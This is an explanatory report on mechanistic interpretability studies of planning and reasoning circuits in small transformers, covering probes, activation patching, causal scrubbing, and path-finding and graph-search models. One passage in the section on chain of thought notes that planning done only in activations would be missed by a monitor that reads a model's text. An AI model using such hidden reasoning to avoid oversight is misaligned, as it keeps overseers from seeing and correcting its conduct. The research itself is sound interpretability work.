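# Planning and Reasoning Circuits in Small Language Models Trained by Next-Token Prediction

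## What would count as a planning or reasoning circuit

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). In next-token prediction, the model is trained on a vast amount of text to assign a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. This objective does not explicitly include goals or chains of inference. Yet a model trained only this way can continue a computer program or a rhyming poem, and both tasks seem to need some preparation. A poet, for example, usually has to think about the rhyme before reaching the last word of the line.

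Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its output, have examined trained models to see whether any such preparation goes on inside them. They hope to find a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation made up of components, and the connections that carry information between them, that jointly contribute to a given behaviour. Whether anyone has found a planning circuit depends a good deal on what counts as planning. Some authors use the word wherever they can predict a model's later words from its internal state, while others require much more.

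### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes a model's input as a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ. For every token in its vocabulary, the model returns the probability that it comes next, as xₙ₊₁. The training loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. It is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adds up these losses and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that can be changed, to lower the sum. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens from the text, even where it would have written something else, which researchers call teacher forcing. When the model generates text, the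 software picks a token from the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, and each run is called a forward pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both read the vector and add something to it. For position i and layer ℓ,

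hᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + fᵢ(ℓ),

where h is the residual stream, a the output of attention and f the output of the feed-forward part. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit, and a standard function (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. The stream can hold a lot of information because it is a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

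Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and all earlier ones, then brings in a mix of their information in proportion to those weights. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. They transform the information already there, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in them.

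Researchers are looking for circuits like the well-known one that Elhage and colleagues found in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, two attention heads together produce the natural continuation, C. A head in the first layer writes information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to the position of C, and raises the probability of C. Neither head can do this alone, and models with a single attention layer do not develop the mechanism.

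### Why a next-token loss might still reward preparation

At first glance, next-token prediction does not seem to train a network to prepare for later tokens, because the loss at position i depends only on the probability of token i+1. Computation at position i that helps predict token i+6 does not reduce the loss at i, and it uses capacity that could have helped predict token i+1.

But heads at later positions read what the network computed at earlier ones, so the loss at a later position depends partly on earlier work. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) makes this precise using the gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves each parameter. If each position i had its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ, and ℓⱼ were the loss at position j, the total gradient would be the sum of the gradients of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ over all pairs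 with i ≤ j. The terms with i = j improve the immediate prediction, while those with i < j change the computation at i to improve a later prediction. The latter create an incentive for pre-caching, which means computing something at one position that is useless for predicting the next token but useful for later ones. How much pre-caching matters in practice is an empirical question.

The network also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can compute in one forward pass. Reading from earlier positions does not remove this limit, because a head in layer 5 can read only what layers 1 to 4 have written, at any position. A small model with few layers may fail at a problem with many steps for this reason alone.

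### How small is small

"Small" here covers a wide range of models. The smallest are transformers with about a million parameters, which researchers train from scratch on puzzles. The researchers know every correct answer, control every training example, and can often design the task so that no shortcut works. The largest are language models with a few billion parameters that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma-2-2B or the smaller members of Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. These were trained on ordinary text, where researchers can seldom be sure that predicting the next word required a plan. Barez and colleagues use a narrower definition, calling models small below one billion parameters and medium-sized from one to ten billion.

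Larger models matter as a comparison because some planning and reasoning mechanisms have been found only in them. These models include Qwen-3 14B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B (B means billion parameters), and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic.

### Reasoning, planning and thinking on paper

Reasoning here means combining several steps to reach an answer. A model asked for the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* could first identify the author as Mary Shelley, then identify Shelley's mother as Mary Wollstonecraft. It could also have memorised a direct link between the novel and Wollstonecraft. Only the first method is reasoning, but both produce the same answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

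Planning means letting a later goal shape earlier output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with improvisation, using the example of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that plans would settle on "rabbit" before starting the second line and choose the other words to lead to it. A model that improvises would write the line token by token and pick a rhyme, "rabbit" or "habit", only when it reached the last word. Both models might write the same line.

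Puzzles about finding a path through a graph test both planning and reasoning to some degree. At a fork, the right next step depends on which branch leads to the goal, so the network must compute something about later steps before choosing the current one. This lookahead takes several steps of inference and serves a later goal.

Planning and reasoning circuits are distinct from chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) points out that anyone can inspect the intermediate steps of a chain of thought, whereas the planning it studies takes place entirely in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on a given input. Each written step also becomes input for the next forward pass, which starts again at the first layer, so a model that writes out its steps can do more of them in sequence than a single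 pass allows. Success with a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model has a circuit that does the same work without writing out the steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies only unwritten planning, partly for safety, because a monitor that reads only a model's text would miss it.

### Ways of looking inside

The easiest tool to use is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers run the model over many texts, record the residual stream vector at some layer and position, and train the classifier to predict a property from it, such as the rhyme word the model later writes. A linear probe can only weigh and add up the numbers in the vector. Ma and Rui's probes, for example, compute softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector and W and b are learned in training. High accuracy on new texts shows that the information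 is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. As Ma and Rui observe of the line break in a couplet, a token that attends strongly to a rhyme word will contain information about the rhyme even if no later computation uses it.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe may pick up a correlate of the property, and that a sufficiently powerful probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. As one safeguard, researchers use a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form the probe cannot extract. A variant called amnesic probing tests more directly whether the model uses the information. It deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction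 and checks whether the model's output gets worse. Worse output is evidence of use, though the deletion may have damaged other information as well. The model may also use the information without its output getting worse, if there is a redundant copy elsewhere.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the end sound of a couplet's first line. They run the first prompt and save the activation at a chosen layer and position, then run the second prompt with the saved activation in place of its own. If the model now writes a second line that rhymes with the first prompt instead of the second, the saved activation carried information that the model relies on. Researchers usually measure the effect by comparing an output measure, such as the difference between the logits of two candidate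 answers, with and without the replacement. Path patching replaces only the signal along a single connection, which helps narrow down the route the information takes. A positive result shows where the information acts, but not how the network computed it. A negative result is harder to interpret, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and other components can compensate when one of them changes.

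*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tests a detailed hypothesis about a circuit by swapping activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain component of a bracket-matching model encodes only the number of open brackets. Replacing its activation with one from any other text with the same number of open brackets should then leave the output unchanged. If performance collapses, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Passing means less when the hypothesis is vague, because one that treats every detail as relevant permits no swaps and so passes trivially. Researchers must supply the hypothesis themselves, so the method suits small models that solve puzzles, where they can guess at the whole algorithm.

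Steering tests a direction by adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on texts with some property minus the average on texts without it. If the text changes as expected, the direction has some causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues caution against inferring a mechanism from this, since one intervention can affect several concepts at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. If α is too large, the model produces gibberish, and the disappearance of an expected word is then weak evidence about whether the model had planned it.

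The most detailed method traces circuits of features. Single neurons make poor units of analysis, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-describes an activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. In the standard version, its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstruction, z lists how strongly each direction is active, and the second term penalises activity, so that most entries end up at zero. With luck, each direction then stands for one recognisable concept, and researchers call it a feature. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation: it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output by way of a few active features. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use have 163,840 features for each layer. To label a feature, they look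 at the texts on which it is most active and at the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers.

To build a circuit from features, Hanna and Ameisen take a single prompt, replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoders, and add a correction for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The rest of the computation is then linear, so the direct effect of any feature on a later feature or an output token can be calculated exactly, but only under these conditions. Because the attention weights are frozen, the circuit leaves out any influence a feature has on where the heads attend, and a plan could well work partly by directing attention.

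There is reason to doubt the features themselves. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. They also cite a test in which cross-layer transcoders, a more elaborate variety, replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with no correction terms. The altered model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts. A traced circuit is therefore best treated as a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model, for instance by setting a feature to zero, and finds the predicted change. Barez and colleagues estimate that even a good circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

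### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for planning comes in three strengths. The weakest is that researchers can decode a later word from the model's activations before the model writes it. Stronger evidence is that this representation causes the later word, so changing the representation changes which word the model writes. The strongest is that the same representation also shapes the words before the later one, so that it fits when it comes.

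Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model should not count as planning just because a probe can decode its future output. Their counterexample is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, since a model that has just written 6 will write 14 four steps later, but each number follows from the one before it without any plan. A model that always produces the same token is an even simpler case. Predictable text tends to be decodable in advance, so a probe's success may reflect only that the text is predictable.

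In place of decodability they set two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, a model has to possess a representation of some token or concept t that

- causes the model to output t at position n + k, with k greater than 1, so that t comes later than the very next token (forward planning);
- causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that make t a fitting continuation (backward planning).

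Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference between the two conditions with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the word "Texas", a model may already have a representation of Austin, and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition. For backward planning, the representation of Austin would also have to cause the word "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. In a sentence that ends in "an accountant", however, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun, so a representation of the noun can affect which article the model writes. Their first experiments use cases like this.

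The backward condition is the more demanding of the two and the harder to test. Most contexts permit many continuations, and Hanna and Ameisen admit that it is difficult to measure whether a line of verse calls for one particular word or merely allows it along with many others.

Nainani and colleagues turn a similar idea into a procedure. They start with features that encode a later token, the target, meaning that the target is among the tokens whose logits the feature raises most. They then subtract the feature's direction from the residual stream at an early position and let the model continue writing. They count a case as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the output. If the feature has an effect only immediately before the model writes the target, they label the case improvisation.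 They leave some cases undecided, such as those where the target already appears in the prompt or where the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

These two definitions can disagree about the same model. If a plan for "rabbit" does not change the line's opening word, it fails Nainani and colleagues' test at that position, though Hanna and Ameisen could still accept it. Nainani and colleagues are more lenient in another way, because they require only that the intermediate words change, not that the original words suited the target. Subtracting a feature might disturb a sentence for reasons unrelated to a plan. They acknowledge such limits and list the test's assumptions, including that the circuit for the next token will contain features related to the planned one. If a model plans in some other way, their search will miss it.

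Ma and Rui's criteria stop one level below backward planning. They use "planning-compatible representation" for cases where a probe decodes the coming rhyme word substantially better at one position than at others, and "causally active planning site" for a position where patching in the activation from a different couplet redirects the rhyme. These terms correspond to decodability and forward planning. Neither sets a condition on the words leading up to the rhyme, so a model can have a causally active planning site without any backward planning.

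For reasoning there are fewer levels of evidence, because the steps happen inside the network and need not shape any intermediate words. In the *Frankenstein* example, decoding "Mary Shelley" from the activations would be weak evidence. Stronger evidence would come from replacing the representation of Mary Shelley with that of another novelist, taken from a different prompt, and checking whether the model now names the other novelist's mother. Barez and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If the model still answers "Mary Wollstonecraft", either it reached the answer by another route, perhaps from memory, or the replacement missed a second copy of the Mary Shelley representation.

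## A 1.2-million-parameter transformer that finds paths in trees

One of the clearest cases of multi-step reasoning inside a transformer comes from a model that only finds paths from the root of a tree to a given leaf. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained the model from scratch and worked out most of the algorithm it had learned.

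### The task and the model

A tree here is a set of numbered nodes joined by edges that lead from parent to child. The root has no parent, and every other node has exactly one. A node with no children is a leaf. In a binary tree, no node has more than two children. Brinkmann and colleagues generated random binary trees with 16 nodes and picked one leaf of each as the goal. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges in shuffled order, each as a source token (the parent) and a target token (the child), then gives the goal and the root. The model has to continue with the rest of the path to the goal, one node at a time.

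Going down a tree is harder than going up, because each node has only one parent but may have several children, and the edge list doesn't directly show which child leads to the goal. The model also has no room to write out intermediate steps, so if the root has two children, it must trace the path between the root and the goal before it writes anything.

The transformer has six layers, each with one attention head, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of those possible, so memorising them could not have helped it much with new ones. On 15,000 new trees, it got every node in the path right 99.7 per cent of the time.

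### Climbing from the goal

The model finds the path by working backwards from the goal, climbing the tree one level per layer until it reaches the path's current node. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining, a term from older, rule-based AI.

To prepare for the later layers, the head in the first layer copies the source of each edge into the position of the edge's target token. In the edge 2→6, for example, the position of the 6 then holds both nodes. The head also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the model will predict the next node.

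The heads in the later layers do the climbing. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads and describe what they do as completing the pattern

[A][B] … [B] → [A].

Given a node B, a deduction head finds the edge in which B is the target and copies that edge's source, A, to the current position. The mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer model looks up the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas a deduction head looks up the token before that occurrence, which in this edge list is always the parent.

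A tree with eight nodes is enough to show the procedure. Its edges are 1→5, 6→8, 7→1, 2→6, 2→3, 4→7 and 4→2, the root is 4 and the goal is 8. The root has two children, 2 and 7, and both lead further down, so nothing in their immediate surroundings gives the answer away. At the last position, the layers do the following:

| Layer | Edge the head finds | Node it adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
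| 1 | none (it copies the goal) | 8 |
| 2 | 6→8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2→6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4→2 | 4 |

The climb has reached 4, the current node. It passed through 2 just before, so 2 is the correct next step. The software appends 2 to the text and runs the network again. At the new last position, the climb goes from 8 to 6 to 2, so the model writes 6. One more pass gives 8, the goal.

The model has six layers and uses one to fetch the goal, so it can climb at most five edges this way. When the goal is closer to the root, the remaining heads stop climbing. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues observed that the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head when the root is four steps from the goal.

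The evidence for the preparatory steps comes from linear probes scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. At the target tokens, a probe for the complete edge scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the source tokens it reached only 0.19, as expected, because a source token cannot attend to the target that follows it. A probe for the goal at the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00. These scores show that the information reaches the positions where the algorithm needs it.

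For the climb itself they used causal scrubbing. If the hypothesis is right, the head in layer ℓ contributes only the identity of the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node at that height, however much they differ elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped head outputs between such trees and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

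(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed the loss after the swap, and L_random the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A value of 1 means that the swap did no harm.

For paths of up to five steps, the result was close to 100 per cent for every head. The model is almost always right, so there is little room for improvements on some trees to offset damage on others in this average. The test is also demanding because the swapped output came from a different tree and would have carried over any other detail the model relied on. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still passed, but those in layers 5 and 6 did not. Swapping their outputs led the model to make confident mistakes, so something other than plain climbing must be happening in those layers.

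### Spare positions as working memory

In a tree with 16 nodes, the goal can be as many as 15 steps from the root. To handle paths longer than five steps, the model climbs from several nodes at once. It uses token positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas or source tokens that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens and describe them as working memory. The first layer copies a node of the tree into each one as a subgoal. The following layers climb from that subgoal while the last position climbs from the real goal.

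Suppose the path runs a→b→c→d→e→f→g→h, the current node is a, which has another child, and the goal is h, seven steps away. After four layers, the last position holds h, g, f and e. If a register token started from e, it now holds e, d, c and b, so the two stretches overlap at e. In the final layers, the last position attends to the register token and copies its stretch, which extends the path several levels at once, from e up to b. Since b is a child of a, the model outputs b.

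This works only if a register token happens to start from a useful node. The model can't choose subgoals based on the goal, because the goal comes after the edge list and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Brinkmann and colleagues examined 1,000 trees and found that each register position tends to start from a particular node. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6. It switches to another node if 6 has not yet appeared in the list, or if 6 is a leaf and so never occurs as a source. This pairing of positions with nodes is partly visible in the weights of the first layer's head. The model therefore solves roughly the same set of subproblems for every tree, and some of the solutions turn out to be useful.

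That makes the register tokens a good example of pre-caching, which Wu and colleagues showed a next-token loss can reward. A stretch of path stored at a comma barely helps the model predict the next edge of a shuffled list, but it helps many tokens later, when the model has to choose a branch.

To check that the register tokens hold these stretches, Brinkmann and colleagues first used the attention patterns to work out which nodes each token should have collected. They could do this because each head puts nearly all its weight on one position. A probe trained to recover those nodes after layer 4 reached an F1 of about 0.93. They then tested whether the model uses the stored stretches by patching the register tokens after layer 4 with activations from a different tree, only at forks, where the model has to choose between branches. The patch had no effect when the goal was up to four steps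 away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The change comes just where the climb at the last position runs out of layers, which is hard to explain unless the register tokens work as hypothesized.

The merging is the least understood part. The patching shows that the last position depends on the register tokens, but not how the network recognises an overlap and joins two stretches of path. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* and also list the merging as an open question. Researchers have since found path merging in transformers that search whole graphs, which the next section covers.

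Much larger models trained on ordinary text also seem to store information at unimportant positions. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that commas and articles carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them lowers performance. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) decoded intermediate results at meaningless filler tokens in two open models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and changed the models' answers by transplanting the contents of those positions.

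### The fallback

When no register token holds the missing part of the path, the heads in layers 5 and 6 use a heuristic, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead.

They worked out the mechanism from the weights of the two heads. Both heads attend to the target token of every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target and raises the logit of its source, and every node already on the path lowers its own logit. In the eight-node tree, suppose the current node is 2, whose children are 6 and 3. The heads don't attend to 2→6 or 2→3, so neither child's logit is lowered. The edge 6→8 raises the logit of node 6, but node 3 is a leaf, so no edge raises its logit. The logits of leaves elsewhere in the tree, such as 5, are lowered, and for most other nodes the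 increases and decreases roughly cancel.

The rule is crude but suits the cases where the model needs it. If the goal is more than one step away, the correct child can't be a leaf, so the rule never steers the model away from it. Long paths also leave few nodes for side branches, so many of the wrong children are leaves. A ten-step path, for example, uses 11 of the 16 nodes and leaves only five. The rule doesn't help at a fork where both children have children of their own, like the root of the eight-node tree.

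Probes on the last position support this account. They could not detect the current node's children at all after layer 4, but scored 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. Probes for whether those children are leaves scored 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6. In a further round of causal scrubbing, Brinkmann and colleagues left unchanged what the last two heads bring in from target tokens and register tokens, and swapped the rest as before. The model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This suggests that the researchers have not missed another important source of information, although it doesn't test what those two heads do with the information.

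### How far the result reaches

Maltoni and Ferrara's replication started from the published code and found three things to change. First, the code scored individual tokens, although Brinkmann and colleagues describe the 99.7 per cent as a score for complete paths. Second, in the generated trees, a parent that was not on the path to the goal always had children with higher numbers than its own, so an edge from 9 to 3 would have revealed that 9 was on the path. Third, each node had two tokens, one for when it was the source of an edge and one for when it was the target, which made the edges easier to read.

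None of this mattered much for the main result. With the bias removed and one token per node, a model of the same size got 99.9 per cent of complete paths right, and Maltoni and Ferrara report that the original findings hold. They inspected attention and activations without intervening on them, so most of the causal evidence still comes from the first study.

A smaller model, with two layers and no feed-forward parts, reached only 54 per cent on the original task. When asked for the path from the leaf up to the root instead, it reached 99.7 per cent after two passes through the training data. Each step up requires only a single lookup, and the model can write down the result before taking the next step. The original task needs the extra layers because the model has to climb the tree internally, without writing down each step.

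Another of their experiments helps explain how the model learned the algorithm from next-token training. They removed one edge from each tree and trained the six-layer model to answer only whether the root was still connected to the goal. Once they had removed the bias, it scored 50 to 60 per cent, barely better than guessing. A model trained to write the whole path also trains on easier predictions, because the last nodes of the path are close to the goal and take only a step or two of climbing. Maltoni and Ferrara observed that the model learned those tokens first, and short paths before long ones. In this task, the next-token loss permitted lookahead and also broke the problem into pieces of increasing difficulty. A next-token loss doesn't always do this, as the failures on star graphs described later in the report show.

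Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether language models trained on ordinary text would solve their synthetic task in a similar way. They trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. For other orders, they offer preliminary observations of similar mechanisms with small variations, such as different register tokens. The high accuracy therefore applies to more kinds of prompt than the explanation does. They also cite earlier work in which small changes to the training settings produced networks with quite different algorithms for the same arithmetic task, so another training run might not have produced the same circuit. Having only one head per layer probably also made the circuit easier to identify, because the model had few ways to spread a computation across components.

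The depth limit matters beyond this model. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that standard next-token training forces a model to unroll a recursive procedure within one forward pass, which pushes it towards shortcuts when it has too few layers to finish. This model's shortcuts work so well that they barely lower its accuracy. They would probably fail much more often on larger trees with long branches on both sides of each fork.

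### Reasoning or planning?

This is reasoning in the sense used here because the model combines several lookups to reach each answer, and causal scrubbing shows that its answers depend on the intermediate results. It is also lookahead because the model computes later parts of the path before it outputs the next node.

It is less clear whether this is planning. It qualifies in the broad sense that a later goal shapes earlier output, since the goal determines every turn. The climb also resembles backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. In the example, the representation of a later node, 6, leads the network to the node that must come before it, 2, and so to an output that makes 6 a fitting continuation.

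Their forward condition is harder to apply. It requires the representation of 6 to cause the model to write 6 later, and Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this. There is reason to doubt that it holds in this model, because at every position along the path the first head fetches the goal from the prompt again and the climb starts afresh. The model could reach 6 on the second pass without having kept anything from the first. The prompt also provides the goal, so the model never has to choose one. The circuit is best described as repeating goal-directed reasoning at every step, with little sign that the model forms a plan once and then carries it out.

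### A proof about gradient descent

Brinkmann and colleagues found their algorithm by reverse-engineering a trained model. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training will produce a path-finding algorithm, though in a simpler transformer and under easier conditions. This transformer has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, and it writes out its intermediate steps.

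The model needs only one head to write the path from goal to root. The head looks up the parent of the current node, the model appends it, and the head looks up the next parent. For the path from root to goal, the model uses two heads and writes the path twice, first upwards and then in reverse. One head finds the next node. The other keeps track of the stage, and switches from climbing to descending when the path reaches the root. Yang and colleagues build this split into the model by allowing the first head to pass on only nodes and the second only a marker for the stage. Training sets the weights that control where each head attends. These weights all start at zero, and Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent drives them towards values that solve the task. The number of steps needed to bring the training loss below a small value ε grows roughly as 1/ε for the upward task and roughly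 as 1/ε^(3/2) for the two-stage task.

They also prove that the trained model works on trees it has not seen, including trees of other shapes. Training uses only perfect binary trees, in which every branch has the same length. When they tested the model numerically on 1,024 trees whose nodes had between zero and three children, the error also fell towards zero.

The setting differs from Brinkmann and colleagues' in ways that matter for hidden lookahead. The one-layer model receives each edge as a single vector that already contains parent and child, so it doesn't need the copying that the six-layer model does in its first layer. It is trained to minimise the squared distance between its output vectors and the correct ones, rather than a next-token loss. Most importantly, its training examples spell out the upward path. The proof therefore shows how a shallow model can use a chain of thought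 in place of depth, but not that training on the downward path alone would teach a model to trace the upward path without writing it out.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, extended this kind of proof to directed graphs with loops and dead ends. They set the first layer of a two-layer model by hand and proved that training the second layer's attention patterns teaches the model depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and backs up when it gets stuck. This model also writes out every move. For deeper models, they constructed suitable weights but did not show that training finds them. With k layers and attention in both directions, their construction can check whether a child leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps of the current node. For six layers that is nine steps, compared with five for the climb that Brinkmann and colleagues' model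 learned.

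## Small transformers trained to search graphs

The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues climbs from the goal one edge per layer. Transformers can also learn to search many more edges in the same number of layers. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs in which a node can have several parents as well as several children, so even a search backward from the goal can follow a wrong path. With the right training graphs, a six-layer model learned to search up to 20 steps ahead in a single forward pass.

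### The task and its difficulty

The graphs are directed and acyclic, so every edge points one way and no path leads back to where it began. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by a start vertex and a goal vertex. The model outputs one token, the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. Vertex 8 has two children, 3 and 4. The correct answer is 3, because it leads to the goal, while 4 leads only to 1, a dead end. Each edge can also be written as a rule in words, such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur". Finding the next vertex then means finding the next step of a proof. Saparov and colleagues also trained models on such sentences, and the models learned in much the same way.

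They measure the difficulty of a puzzle by its lookahead,

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|),

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that share no other vertex with P, and the bars denote length in edges. The formula takes the smaller of two lengths because a model can settle the choice in two ways. It can follow the right branch as far as the goal, or follow all the wrong branches until they end. In the example, both take two steps, so the lookahead is 2.

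### Which training graphs teach search

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. For a "naive" graph, they put the vertices in a line and gave each one up to four parents, chosen at random from the vertices before it. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2. Larger lookaheads are exponentially rarer, and those above 6 almost never occur. In a "star" graph, several chains of equal length extend from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

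To build a "balanced" graph, they first chose the lookahead uniformly at random. They then built a path of that length to the goal and at least one wrong branch of equal length or one edge longer. At this stage, only the start would have no parent and every other vertex would have exactly one, which a model could exploit instead of searching. They therefore added a chain leading into the start, as well as more vertices with random connections.

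Each model had six layers with one attention head per layer and was trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 vertices. The table shows percentage accuracy on new graphs. Columns labeled with a lookahead are for balanced graphs.

| Trained on | Naive graphs | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
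| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The naive model's accuracy falls to 26 per cent at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some graphs of that kind. That is roughly what it would score by picking one of the start vertex's children at random. The scores near 50 per cent are also consistent with guessing, because at lookaheads of 14 or more, a graph of 41 vertices has room for only one wrong branch of full length. Testing only on naive graphs would have missed this failure, because the model scores 99 per cent on them.

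The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 99 per cent at a lookahead of 13 and 96 per cent at 14, but its accuracy fell to 84 per cent at 15 and was at chance from 17 onward.

### Tracing the computation on a single prompt

Causal scrubbing requires a hypothesis about the algorithm in advance. Saparov and colleagues instead developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one prompt at a time:

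1. Run the model and record its activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, change each of the last token's attention weights, once to zero and once to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the logit of the model's answer by more than a set threshold, mark that attention operation as important.
3. Repeat this in the earlier layers, where an operation also counts as important if it strongly affects an important operation in the last layer.
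4. Find out what information each important operation depends on. To do this, replace a vertex in the prompt with one that doesn't occur there, or blank out the encoding of a position, and check whether the match between the two tokens involved gets stronger or weaker.
5. Work upwards from the first layer, where each token contains only its own identity and position. Keep an operation only if the information it depends on could have arrived through operations already kept, and if it has a route to the output.

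The result is a circuit for that prompt, with a list of the vertices that each token must have information about at each layer. The number of forward passes the method needs grows with the number of layers, the square of the prompt length and the number of input features tested. With six layers and 128 tokens, a single prompt takes about 98,000 passes per feature, so the method in this form suits only small models.

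### Merging paths at every vertex

The circuits suggest an algorithm that Saparov and colleagues call exponential path merging. Each vertex's token stores a set of vertices reachable from that vertex. In each layer, the token attends to the token of a vertex on the boundary of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. All the vertex tokens do this in parallel.

A chain that runs 1→2→3→…→9 shows how quickly the sets can grow. The table follows vertex 1:

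| Layer | Vertex it copies from | Set stored there | Set at vertex 1 afterwards | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 8 |

The last step works because vertex 5 has been building its own set in the meantime. After ℓ layers, a set can span 2^(ℓ−1) edges. The tree model's deduction heads would need eight layers to cover the same eight edges, plus the layer that fetches the goal. The tree model's register tokens also store stretches of path for later merging, but path merging stores them at every vertex and joins them repeatedly.

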